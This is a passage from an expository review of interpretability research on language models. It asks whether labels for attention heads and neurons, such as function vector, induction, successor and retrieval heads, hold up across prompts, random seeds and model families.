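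Quirke then tested head 0.0, the leading head of the set, by itself. Restoring its original output at positions in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it, compared with only 6% at the answer positions. So the head has most of its effect while the model processes the question, which is where one would expect the model to represent the requested operation.

For the transfer test, Quirke took the head's output from a prompt that required adding hours and put it into a matched prompt that required subtracting them. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, making that answer more than three times as likely, but this looks like a success only if the control is ignored.

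The control used two prompts that required the same operation, so there was no operation to transfer, but the log-probability of the first prompt's answer still rose by 1.338. Moving all five heads gave the same pattern, with a rise of 1.328 against 1.600 for the control. Other candidate answers, including impossible ones, also became more likely. The patch seems to have carried over much of the first prompt's context rather than the instruction to add.

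The result is less surprising because this head is in the first layer, where its input is the tokens' own vectors, before any other component has processed them. It can pass on words such as "after", along with the numbers and everything else it attends to, but there is no earlier layer whose results it could use.

The heads that passed the repair test in other combinations failed the transfer test in different ways:

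| Model and task | Head | Damage repaired from prompt positions | Change in log-probability of the other prompt's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0.0 | 0.82 | +1.209 | Larger rise in the control |
| Llama, number properties | 0.5 | 1.00 | +0.001 | No effect |
| Llama, comparisons | 8.11 | 0.95 | −0.210 | Wrong direction |
| Llama, comparisons | 6.4 | 1.04 | −0.015 | Almost no effect |
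| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 1.02 | +0.001 | No effect |
| Mistral, comparisons | 8.1 | 0.95 | +0.126 | Control moved at least as much |

Quirke suggests calling heads like 25.12 in Mistral "stabilizers". The model needs them to keep processing the prompt properly, but they don't seem to hold a record of the operation that works anywhere else.

Qwen's most selective arithmetic head, 23.12, has a different role. Restoring it at the prompt positions repaired 2% of the damage, and restoring it at the answer positions repaired all of it. The head therefore supports the answer as the model writes it and probably doesn't select the operation. The label "arithmetic" is also doubtful. Removing the head hurt arithmetic most when measured by log-probability, but when Quirke counted answers that changed from right to wrong, the damage was 9.2% for arithmetic and 10.0% for another task.

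### How much the failed transfers prove

A failed transfer could also mean that the test isn't sensitive enough. Quirke ran two positive controls to check this:

- In a prompt that left the task open, injecting a direction averaged from examples made the model perform the intended task. The basic technique can therefore detect a movable state when nothing in the prompt competes with it.
- Quirke trained a tiny transformer to add and subtract, using three random seeds. In one of the three, the residual stream developed a compact state that could override the operation in the prompt, and the technique recovered it.

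Neither control matches the main experiment, where the output of one or a few heads in a large model has to override an operation stated explicitly in the prompt. The open prompt contained nothing to override, and the tiny model carried its movable state in the residual stream, not in a single head's output. Quirke therefore concludes only that the tested heads didn't produce a clean transfer under these conditions. The study doesn't show that the models lack a movable record of the operation.

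Another experiment used directions in Qwen's residual stream instead of heads. The prompts had the form (a + b) × c or (a + b) + c, with some using subtraction inside the brackets instead of addition. A direction that clearly separated the two inner operations did not change the answer from the result of one operation to the result of the other. This test passed its validity checks, but the corresponding test in Llama did not, so the Llama test provides no evidence either way.

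Quirke also uses only 25 prompts per task family and reports point estimates for the transfers between heads without full confidence intervals or corrections for the number of tests. These limitations hardly matter for changes of 0.001, but they make comparisons such as 1.209 against 1.338 less certain. It is safe to conclude that the clock head's transfer effect was no greater than the control's, but not that it was smaller.

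How much a failed transfer counts against a label depends on what the label claims. "Selects addition" implies that the head's output should have some effect when moved to another prompt, but "needed for addition" doesn't imply this. Even a head that helps select the operation could fail to transfer if twenty other heads still carry the instruction to subtract. The failures are therefore compatible with a function spread over many heads, but they count against the claim that one of these heads performs it alone.

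### Function vectors

Some internal states do work in a new prompt. Todd and colleagues showed this in 2024 with function vectors, which add together the outputs of a small set of heads. Researchers usually obtain one from prompts that teach a task through examples, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →". The procedure has four steps:

1. Run many such prompts and average each head's output at the last token.
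2. Scramble the examples so that they no longer show a consistent relation, as in "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →".
3. Insert one head's average output into the scrambled prompt and measure how much the probability of "dirty" rises. Repeat this for every head.
4. Add up the outputs of the heads with the largest effects. The sum is the function vector.

Adding this vector to the residual stream of a different prompt can make the model perform the task there, including in ordinary text without examples. Function vectors are good evidence that a model can represent a task in a form that transfers between prompts. Researchers have since identified function vector heads in a range of models.

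This transfer is easier than Quirke's because a function vector combines several heads and averages over many prompts, which removes much of the context that contaminated the clock experiment. The new prompt also often doesn't specify a task, so there is less for the vector to override.

Even function vectors depend on the prompt's format as well as the task. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested four Llama and Qwen models on seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice. Within a format, the function vectors were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B. But the antonym vectors from open-ended questions and from multiple choice were almost at right angles to each other.

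Opiełka and colleagues then searched for heads that represent a relation in the same way in every format. For each head, they compared its outputs on all pairs of 1,050 prompts. A head scored high if its outputs were similar whenever two prompts had the same relation, regardless of format. They called the summed outputs of the highest-scoring heads a concept vector.

The heads with the largest causal effects and the heads with the most consistent representations were mostly different. In all four models, the two top-five lists shared no heads, and the top-twenty lists shared at most four. However, the top-hundred lists for Llama 3.1 8B shared 28 heads, while random lists would share about ten.

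Opiełka and colleagues compared the two kinds of vector on prompts with two competing tasks. A prompt contains three examples of antonyms, then two of translation into French, then a word such as "salty". Without an added vector, Llama 3.1 70B usually continued with the translation and gave the antonym "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows which token gained most when they added an antonym vector.

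| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended, French | "su", probably the start of "sucré" (sweet), +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts reproduced the bracket that begins an answer in that format, not the antonym. The concept vector pointed to the right word every time. This example covers one word in one model, but the wider results show the same trade-off. Function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects.

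The name "antonym heads" fits the function vector heads better if it means that the heads make the model produce an antonym, because patching from one format into another still identified them, and not the concept heads, as having a causal effect. The concept heads fit better if the name means that the heads represent the relation itself. But concept vectors had almost no effect unless the prompt already contained examples of the relation, so these heads don't seem able to start the task by themselves.

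It isn't clear how the two sets of heads are related. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads may detect the relation and the function vector heads then apply it, or that the concept heads are a backup that normally has little effect. Their search also required a head to represent all seven relations consistently, so it could have missed a head that does so only for antonyms.

### An effect through a dormant route

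A successful intervention can be misleading as well. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described one way for this to happen in 2023, for experiments that patch a single direction inside a component rather than its whole output. Quirke cites their result as a reason to treat successful patches with caution. A network with three hidden units shows how it works. For an input x, the units and the output are

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, output = 2h₂ + h₃

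The output always equals x, and all the information reaches it through h₃. Unit h₁ varies with the input but isn't connected to the output. Unit h₂ is connected to the output but never varies, so the route through h₂ is dormant.

We now run the network on x = 1 and patch in activations from a run with x = 3, but only along the direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally. The sum h₁ + h₂ is 1 before the patch and 3 in the other run, so the patch adds 1 to each of the two units. This gives h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, while h₃ is still 1. The output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as if the input had been 3.

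In normal use, this direction doesn't carry the input to the output, because h₂ is always zero. A researcher could conclude from the patch that it does. The patch combined a unit that holds the information with a unit that can affect the output, and so created a route that the network never uses. Makelov and colleagues reported cases of this in IOI and factual recall. They also argued that it could explain why editing a fact works in layers where tracing doesn't find it.

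In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They attributed the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The dispute is partly about what an explanation should do. Someone who wants to control the output may be satisfied with any direction that works reliably, but a label for how the model normally computes its answer must describe a route that is active without the patch.

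If patching one direction changes the answer but patching the whole component that contains it does not, the effect may come from a dormant route. In the three-unit network, for example, replacing both h₁ and h₂ with their complete values from the other run gives h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 0, and the output stays at 1.

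## Retraining the same model from another random seed

The experiments so far mostly examined one trained model at a time, so they can't show whether training would produce the same parts again. The most direct way to find out is to retrain the model from a different random seed, with the same architecture and data, and look for the same parts.

The seed determines a model's initial weights and often the order of its training data. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) varied both in *PolyPythias*, training nine more copies of each of five Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. Copies of the same size scored about equally well on standard tests, apart from two unusual runs at 410M, but they often gave different answers to the same multiple-choice question. Their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. We should therefore expect some internal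 differences between models that differ only in seed.

### Why head 5 of layer 3 has no fixed job

If head 5 of layer 3 copies names in one model, head 5 of layer 3 in a retrained model probably does something else. The order of the heads in a layer is arbitrary, and their initial weights are drawn at random from the same distribution, so chance decides which head takes on a given role. If exactly one of a layer's 12 heads copies names in each run, the chance that it has the same number in both is 1 in 12.

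The layer is less arbitrary, because a head in layer 3 can use the results of layer 2 but not those of layer 4. Researchers who match heads by behavior can therefore also check whether the matched heads are in the same layer. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five senses in which two models can share a mechanism. The table applies them to previous-token heads.

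| Sense | What someone might claim about previous-token heads |
|---|---|
| Function | Both models have heads that do this job |
| Position | The heads are in the same layer, or equally far through the model |
| Development | The heads appear after the same amount of training |
| Relation to other parts | The heads supply information to the same kind of later head |
| Place in weight space | The heads' weights have a similar geometric arrangement |

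Trott thinks two mechanisms probably have to match only in function to count as the same, though matching in the other senses strengthens the case. A label like "previous-token head" doesn't specify where the head is in the model, so it can still apply after retraining even if the head is in a different layer.

### Previous-token heads in 36 models

Trott then tested two of the five senses, development and position, in nine seeds each of Pythia-14M, 70M, 160M and 410M. The models read sentences from ten English stories. For a sentence of n tokens, each head's score was

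score = (A₂,₁ + A₃,₂ + … + Aₙ,ₙ₋₁) / (n − 1)

where Aᵢ,ⱼ is again the share of attention that position i gives to position j. A head that always attends to the previous token scores 1.

In every size, each model's highest score began to rise sharply at around 1,000 training steps, after about 2 billion of the 300 billion tokens that Pythia models train on. A single curve with the training step as its only input explained 95% of the variation across all 36 models and their checkpoints. The rise started slightly earlier in larger models, which also reached higher scores.

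The timing is less precise than these figures suggest. Pythia's public checkpoints jump from step 512 to 1,000 and then to 2,000, so two runs could differ by several hundred steps undetected. Trott also reports an average correlation of 0.99 between the curves for different seeds of the same model size, but any two curves that stay low and then rise at roughly the same point will correlate strongly. It is still safe to say that these heads appear early in every run.

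The position of previous-token heads varied more. Pythia-14M has six layers, and its strongest previous-token head was in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across the four model sizes, these heads tended only weakly toward the middle layers. When Trott divided each head's score by the attention from tokens to themselves, the results for position changed but those for timing stayed the same.

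None of this tests whether the heads have the same function. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott calls the method "a purely behavioral assessment" and notes that establishing function would take a causal intervention.

### Heads that tell two meanings apart

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for a more specialized role. The noun "lamb" means meat in "marinated lamb" but an animal in "friendly lamb". In the main release of Pythia-14M, one head in layer 3 gave the adjective 0.76 of its attention when the model processed the noun. To test whether this head matters, they measured how well the model's representations of such nouns predicted people's judgments of how related two uses are. The representations explained only about 15% of the variation in those judgments. Disabling the attention of this head, another head in layer 3, or both removed about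 a fifth more of that score than disabling other heads in the same layer.

The attention measurements were then repeated in the nine other seeds of Pythia-14M. The largest rise came between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in every seed. The head that attended most to the adjective was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

This may be the previous-token head again rather than a second kind of head that reliably returns. The adjective comes immediately before the noun in all of these sentences, so a previous-token head would score highly too. When Rivière and Trott put other words between the two, as in "friendly sort of lamb", the original model's strongest head attended mainly to "of". Only the other head in layer 3 still attended to the adjective. When a verb determined the meaning instead, mostly different heads responded.

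Rivière and Trott didn't repeat these stricter tests, or the ablations, in the other seeds. The two studies also used the same nine models and found the same split between layers 3 and 4. So many of the "disambiguation heads" in the retrained models could simply be previous-token heads.

### A stability score for every head

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, scored all the heads in a model instead of starting from a label. They used 26 architectures, counting each training algorithm as a separate one. Of these, 24 are small models that combine

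- 2, 4 or 8 layers,
- 8 or 16 heads per layer,
- MLPs or no MLPs, and
- one of two training algorithms, Adam or AdamW.

The other two are versions of GPT-2 small, one trained with each algorithm. Bali and colleagues trained every small architecture 50 times and each version of GPT-2 small five times, for a total of 1,210 models.

They computed the stability of a head as follows:

1. Choose one run as the anchor and pick a head in it. Record all its attention weights on each of 100 prompts.
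2. Do the same for a head in the same layer of another run. For each prompt, compute the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights, then average over prompts.
3. Repeat this for every head in that layer of the other run, and keep the highest average. This is the best match.
4. Find the best match in every remaining run, and average the results.

A three-token prompt is enough to show how this works. Token 1 can attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is always 1. In this example, the anchor head attends to the previous token, and the layer in the other run has two heads, P and Q.

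| Head | Token 2's attention to tokens 1, 2 | Token 3's attention to tokens 1, 2, 3 | Similarity to anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | |
| P | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.97 |
| Q | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.67 |

For P, multiplying the matching weights and adding the products gives 1 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.5. Dividing this by the lengths of the two lists of weights, √3 and √2.22, gives 0.97. P is the best match, so this run contributes 0.97. If the best matches in two further runs were 0.90 and 0.65, the anchor head's stability would be the average of the three, 0.84.

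Bali and colleagues found that heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. When they allowed a head to match any head in the other model, most heads still matched best with one at a similar depth, but the best match for a middle-layer head was more often in a neighboring layer.

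Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Training with AdamW, which works like Adam but also shrinks the weights slightly at every step, raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLPs, while the models predicted text about as well as before. Bali and colleagues had tried AdamW because layers with large query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. They report a correlation between query weight size and stability for each architecture. The correlations for the two-layer models are uninformative, because a correlation over two points can only be 1 or −1. In the other 18 architectures, the correlations are all negative, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96.

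The 0.70 comes from a model trained with plain Adam, but developers of large models commonly use AdamW. The figure may therefore understate how stable ordinary models are.

### How much the score means

Bali and colleagues don't report a chance baseline, such as the score for heads in untrained models, so 0.70 is hard to interpret. In the example, Q attends to the wrong word at the third token and still scores 0.67, because every head has the same attention at the first token and there is little room for difference at the second.

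The same arithmetic explains part of the effect of prompt length. In a prompt of n tokens, a head that always attends to the previous token and a head that always attends to the first token attend to the same token only at the first two positions, so their similarity is 2/n. That is 0.4 for a prompt of 5 tokens and 0.04 for one of 50. Longer prompts may well reveal real differences between runs, as Bali and colleagues suggest, but they would also lower the score for unrelated heads.

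Taking the best match also raises the score, since the highest of eight or sixteen similarities will be fairly high even if none of the heads is a true counterpart. Scores rose slightly when Bali and colleagues allowed matches from all layers, which they attribute to the larger number of candidates. Several heads in the anchor can also share one best match, so a retrained model could lack some of the anchor's heads without this showing in the score.

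This matters most in the early and late layers, where Bali and colleagues found that heads within the same model resemble each other. If all eight heads in a layer have nearly the same attention pattern, each will closely match some head in another run, even if it has no counterpart of its own. Heads in the middle layers are harder to match because they are more distinctive. The dip there could partly reflect how varied the heads are rather than how reliably training produces them. The comparison between Adam and AdamW is safer because it uses the same prompts and number of candidates for both, although AdamW could also raise the score by making the heads within a layer more alike.

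Matching attention patterns also don't show that two heads write the same information, or that they write much at all. Heads often put nearly all their attention on the first token of the text. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, explain this as a way of switching a head off. In one version of GPT-2 medium, the typical head's output is about 19 times smaller when it attends to the first token than when it attends to other tokens. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* reports that, on average, more than 12% of heads are inactive in three model families. Two inactive heads would have almost identical attention patterns, but this would not be evidence that they share a function.

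Bali and colleagues also found weak evidence that, in deeper layers, the unstable heads tend to matter more. They set each head's output to zero, measured how much worse the model predicted text, and compared that with the head's stability. They describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy, and each one covers only the 8, 12 or 16 heads in a layer. If the pattern holds, the heads that researchers would most like to label are the hardest to find again.

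They also found the residual stream more stable than the heads, but they used a different measure for each. The measure for the residual stream, CKA, compares which prompts each model represents as similar. It ignores rotations, so two models can score highly even if the same information lies along different directions. The residual stream's higher score is therefore weak evidence that it is more stable than the heads. It is still plausible that the combined result varies less than the contributions of single heads. Van der Wal and colleagues trained classifiers on the representations in their Pythia models to recover seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and topics, and the results were similar across seeds.

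The largest of these models is GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters and only five runs per algorithm. Training 50 copies of a current model would be far too expensive, so nobody knows whether heads in such models are more or less stable than in these smaller ones.

### Looking for the same function

Interventions are a better test of function. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) used them on the IOI task in GPT-2 small and in five models with the same architecture that differ from each other only in seed. All six models chose the right name in at least 98.9% of cases.

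He et al. patched a set of heads with activations from a prompt that has a different answer, and counted the patch as a success if the output followed the other prompt. They tested all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential heads in each model, then looked for the smallest set that succeeded more often than a chosen threshold. Such a set is much smaller than the 26-head IOI circuit because it only has to include heads that carry the answer, not the heads that work it out.

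At the lower of two thresholds, GPT-2 small needed three heads and each of the five seeds needed two. No other pair of heads in those five models was enough. At a 95% threshold, some seeds needed two heads and others three.

These counts don't show whether the heads are name movers in every seed, but they suggest that a few heads carry the answer each time, as retrained name movers would have to. The difference between two and three heads shouldn't be given much weight, because a change in a pair's success rate from 94.9% to 95.1% is enough to change the count. In one model, the count went from two to three and back during the second half of training while accuracy stayed about the same. So the count can vary as much during a single run as it does across the five seeds.

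Sometimes a retrained model reaches the same accuracy in a different way. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines small models trained on sequences of brackets. In most runs, the specialized attention was in layer 1. A model trained from one additional seed had it in layer 0 and matched distant brackets about as well, so a label that included the layer would have been wrong for that model.

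### Most neurons have no counterpart

Gurnee and colleagues looked for matching neurons, and their study includes the kind of baseline that Bali and colleagues lack. They used five seeds each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, and ran 100 million tokens of text through the models. For every neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activity correlated with it most strongly. As a baseline, they replaced the other model's neurons with random mixtures of the neurons in each layer and searched again. A neuron's score was

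excess correlation = average over the other models of (best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures)

The mixtures contain largely the same information as the neurons. If a neuron matches a mixture as well as it matches any real neuron, the other model may represent the same thing, but no single neuron in it is a counterpart. A neuron whose best match averages 0.75 for neurons and 0.20 for mixtures has an excess correlation of 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5.

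Few neurons had a close counterpart in models trained from other seeds. The share was about 1.3% in GPT-2 medium (1,253 of 98,304 neurons), about 1.3% in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. These figures depend a lot on the threshold. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared five seeds of GPT-2 small and found that, three quarters of the way through training, 11.3% of neurons passed a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% passed 0.5 and 2.4% passed 0.6.

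The neurons that recur are unusually easy to label. For 18 of the 26 letters, Gurnee and colleagues found universal neurons that respond to the letter and to words beginning with it. Another universal neuron responds when the previous token contains a comma, and others respond to medical texts or to places in Canada. Since researchers prefer to label neurons with clear meanings, a neuron with a published label may be more likely to recur than these percentages suggest. The search also misses concepts that a model spreads over several neurons. Sparse autoencoder features might capture those concepts better.

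Universal neurons seem to last once they have formed. Nandan and colleagues found that more than 80% of those at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. They also report that setting all universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others had little effect. That is hard to believe as stated, because the others make up about 94% of neurons, and the result needs replication. Removing universal neurons in the first layer did by far the most damage. Gurnee and colleagues found that many neurons in the first two layers respond to one particular word or part of a word, so removing them may deprive every later layer of basic information about the text.

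Models trained from different random seeds can have similar kinds of neurons at each depth, even where individual neurons don't match. Gurnee and colleagues examined which tokens each neuron makes more or less likely. In all five seeds of GPT-2 medium, neurons that promote a group of related tokens, such as years, became more common from about the middle of the model onward. In the last layers, neurons that suppress such groups became much more common instead. A researcher who retrained the model could expect to find suppression neurons near the end, but would have to search again to identify them.

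## Comparing model sizes and families

Models of different sizes have less in common than retrained copies of one model, and models from different developers may share little beyond the transformer design. A label that fits all of them therefore describes something that isn't specific to one training recipe. Since a head's number in one model doesn't identify a matching head in another, researchers usually run the test that defined the label on every head of the new model.

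### Induction heads

"Induction head" has probably traveled further than any other label. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain how two heads in different layers work together to continue a repeated sequence. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again:

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information from each token to the next one. The residual stream at "Lovelace" now contains the information that "Ada" came just before.
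2. At the second "Ada", the induction head looks for a position that "Ada" came just before. It attends to "Lovelace" and raises that word's score.

This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, but it takes at least two layers, because without the earlier head, nothing at "Lovelace" indicates what the previous token was.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. Induction heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in models with two or more layers, but never formed in one-layer models. The researchers then changed the architecture so that a head could also match on the token before the one it attends to. With this change, one-layer models became much better at using earlier text, and deeper models did so sooner. Apart from some small models trained on a different dataset, all the models were trained on the same text in the same order, which makes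 the similar timing less surprising.

Olsson and colleagues could trace the two steps through the weights only in small models without MLPs. In larger models, they called a head an induction head if, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and raised that token's score. Heads that meet this definition can still differ a lot. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one scored 0.75 for attending to the right place and 0.89 for copying, while another scored 0.85 and 0.20. The second head also helps with translation, attending to the matching word in another language. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers have to process its output further.

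### Successor heads

Successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", also recur across model sizes and families. Gould and colleagues used the same test of the heads' weights to find them in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

They also examined how the heads represent order. In Pythia-1.4B, a sparse autoencoder found features for the last digit of a number. The feature for 2 is present in "2", "32" and "172", but also in "second" and "February". A linear probe trained only on numerals recovered the last digit of an item's position for 94 of 102 other items, such as months and number words.

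These features affect the head's output. When Gould and colleagues subtracted the feature for 5 from "fifth" and added the one for 7, the output favored "eighth". When the new digit was larger, these edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. They mostly failed when the new digit was smaller, and they didn't work for days or letters.

Gould and colleagues report similar features in the other models. This is stronger evidence of a match than behavior alone, because the heads seem to use the same kind of information as well as give the same answers. But the researchers studied the other uses of a successor head, such as completing acronyms, in only one model, so we can't assume that successor heads in other models have them too.

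### The same algorithm in different heads

Testing a label for a whole circuit means checking whether its heads still work together in the same way. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studies circuits for four tasks, including IOI, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points over 300 billion tokens of training.

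Name movers appeared in models of every size that learned IOI, after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens. But the heads in this role could change. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, the model's main successor head, 5.9, lost its successor behavior just as head 11.0 showed more of it, and the model's performance hardly changed.

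To check whether the algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of each step in the IOI circuit its labeled heads explain:

share explained = effect of ablating the labeled heads / effect of ablating everything that could influence this step

For instance, they compared the effect of ablating the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers with the effect of ablating the influence of all earlier heads. Once the circuit had formed, the shares stayed fairly steady, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name movers and copy suppression heads together. This held in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The smallest model never learned the task.

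Tigges and colleagues selected the heads again at each checkpoint, requiring that they behave as labeled and that ablating them hurt performance. So the results show that the roles persist, whichever heads fill them. The selection didn't guarantee this, because the labeled heads could have come to explain only a small part of each step of the computation. Pythia-160M had name movers through most of training, although head 4.6 was one for less than a tenth of it.

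Pythia-160M's circuit has no duplicate token heads, while those of the larger models do. Whether a label fits another model family can also depend on its wording. "Copy suppression head" fits heads in both GPT-2 small and Pythia, but "negative name mover", which describes their effect on the right answer, fits only those in GPT-2 small, where they lower the score of the right name. In Pythia, both names already have high scores before these heads act, and the heads mostly suppress the name that occurs twice, which helps the model.

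Tigges and colleagues caution that they studied one model family and simple tasks, and that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. The parts of models in other families may also have less distinct roles, as the replication of the fact-recall study suggested for Llama 3.1 8B.

### What induction heads contribute

A label can hold up in every model even if a broader claim about the part it names does not. Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text. They measured in-context learning as the model's prediction error at the 50th token of a text minus its error at the 500th. They acknowledged that they had strong evidence from ablations in small models but only correlations in large ones.

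Many researchers use "in-context learning" more narrowly, to mean picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Induction heads seemed to matter for this too. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that in one test on Llama 3 8B, ablating the top 1% of induction heads lowered accuracy from 69.8% to 49.7%, while ablating random heads lowered it to 65.2%. But on some other tasks, ablating induction heads hurt performance no more than ablating random ones.

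Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose summed output can make a model perform a task in a new prompt. They used seven Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters), four GPT-2 models (117 million to 1.6 billion) and Llama 2 7B. They gave every head two scores:

- **Induction score:** the share of attention that the head gives to the token that should come next, when 50 random tokens appear twice in a row.
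- **Function vector score:** how much the head's average output helps on prompts with scrambled examples, the measure that researchers use to build function vectors.

In seven of the twelve models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function vector scores. In the other five, the two top groups shared 5% to 15% of their heads. But the scores are correlated. In most models, the top function vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Ablating one kind of head can therefore also remove some of the other kind's function.

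When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads, they left out any head in the top 2% for function vectors, and vice versa. They ablated 1% to 20% of each model's heads by replacing each head's output with an average, then tested the model on 19 tasks with ten examples in every prompt.

| | Induction heads | Function vector heads |
|---|---|---|
| When they appear in Pythia's 143,000 training steps | Around step 1,000 | Around step 16,000 |
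| Ablation's effect on learning from examples, models above 1 billion parameters | About the same as ablating random heads | Large drop in accuracy |
| Ablation's effect on the gap between the 50th and 500th tokens, models above 345 million parameters | Larger | Smaller |

So the two meanings of in-context learning depend on different heads, and much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues comes from the choice of measure. In Pythia-70M, the smallest model, the two kinds of head were about equally important for learning from examples, but the difference in their importance grew with model size.

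The comparison somewhat favors function vector heads, because their score already measures an effect on answers to prompts with examples, while the induction score measures only attention to random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt scored and tested heads on different tasks, which rules out simple overfitting but doesn't remove this advantage. But this advantage doesn't explain why removing up to a fifth of all heads in order of induction score did about as little damage as removing random heads.

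Function vectors also did not work equally well in every model. Adding one to a prompt with scrambled examples restored most of the lost accuracy in most models, but not in Pythia-2.8B. The heads' scores were very low in Llama 2 7B.

In the Pythia models, many function vector heads began as induction heads and became less like them during training. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the other direction. They suggest that induction may help a model learn the more complex function vector mechanism. If so, induction heads could be important for acquiring an ability that no longer depends on them in the finished model. Testing this would require removing induction heads during training.

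### Retrieval heads

Retrieval heads are a harder test of whether labels generalize, because researchers have studied them in current model families and on practical tasks. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found these heads by hiding a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asking a question that only this sentence answers. A head scores a point each time the model writes a token from the hidden sentence while the head attends most strongly to that token in the sentence. Its retrieval score is its points divided by the number of tokens in the sentence.

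Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. They called a head a retrieval head if it scored above 0.1. In models from the Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral families, only about 3% to 6% of heads scored that high.

Ablations suggested that the models depend on these heads. In a version of Llama 2 7B adapted to long texts, masking the top 20 lowered accuracy on the hidden-sentence test to 63.6%, compared with 94.7% after masking 20 random heads. That test is artificial, but masking retrieval heads also made Mistral 7B worse at answering questions about news articles. Its score fell by 9.2 points with 50 of them masked and by 23.1 with 100 masked, while masking random heads made little difference.

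"Universal" here means that every model tested has a small group of such heads. *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks* (Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues) tests whether these groups also have a similar internal organization, for example with some heads for finding dates and others for names. Its three models are instruction-tuned and have 7 to 8 billion parameters each, and its eight tasks involve extracting facts from the annual reports US companies file with the securities regulator.

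For each of eight tasks, the researchers ranked the attention heads by how well they retrieve the text relevant to the question. They then ablated the top heads for one task and measured accuracy on all eight. Within each model, this generally lowered accuracy on the other tasks too, which suggests that the tasks share a pool of retrieval heads rather than each using a separate group.

Anand and colleagues then compared the models in two ways:

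- **Which task's heads do the most damage when removed?** The models hardly agreed. After an adjustment for the number of heads removed, the results in one model explained only 2% to 15% of the variation in another.
- **Which tasks suffer most from the removals?** Here the results in one model explained 18% to 59% of the variation in another.

If removing the heads found with one task is especially destructive in one model, we can predict little from this about the effect in another model. It is somewhat easier to predict which tasks will fail, perhaps because some tasks are harder or depend more on exact wording in every model.

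The models may retrieve facts in similar ways despite the low agreement on heads. If a model uses mostly the same heads for all eight tasks, the lists for different tasks will be similar, and removing the heads on any of them will do similar damage. The remaining differences could be mostly noise, which wouldn't match between models even if their mechanisms were identical. The results are stronger evidence against task-specific names, such as "revenue head", than against "retrieval head".

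Activation patching supports the general label. When Anand and colleagues restored the ablated heads' original outputs, the right answer regained a substantial part of its lost log-probability, sometimes nearly all of it. Restoring random heads, low-ranked heads or other heads from the same layers didn't have this effect.

But the heads in the pool aren't interchangeable. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* reports that the heads doing the retrieval change from one generated token to the next, and that heads chosen for their average score can't effectively replace the ones active at a given token. A published list of retrieval heads therefore reflects an average over many tokens and prompts.

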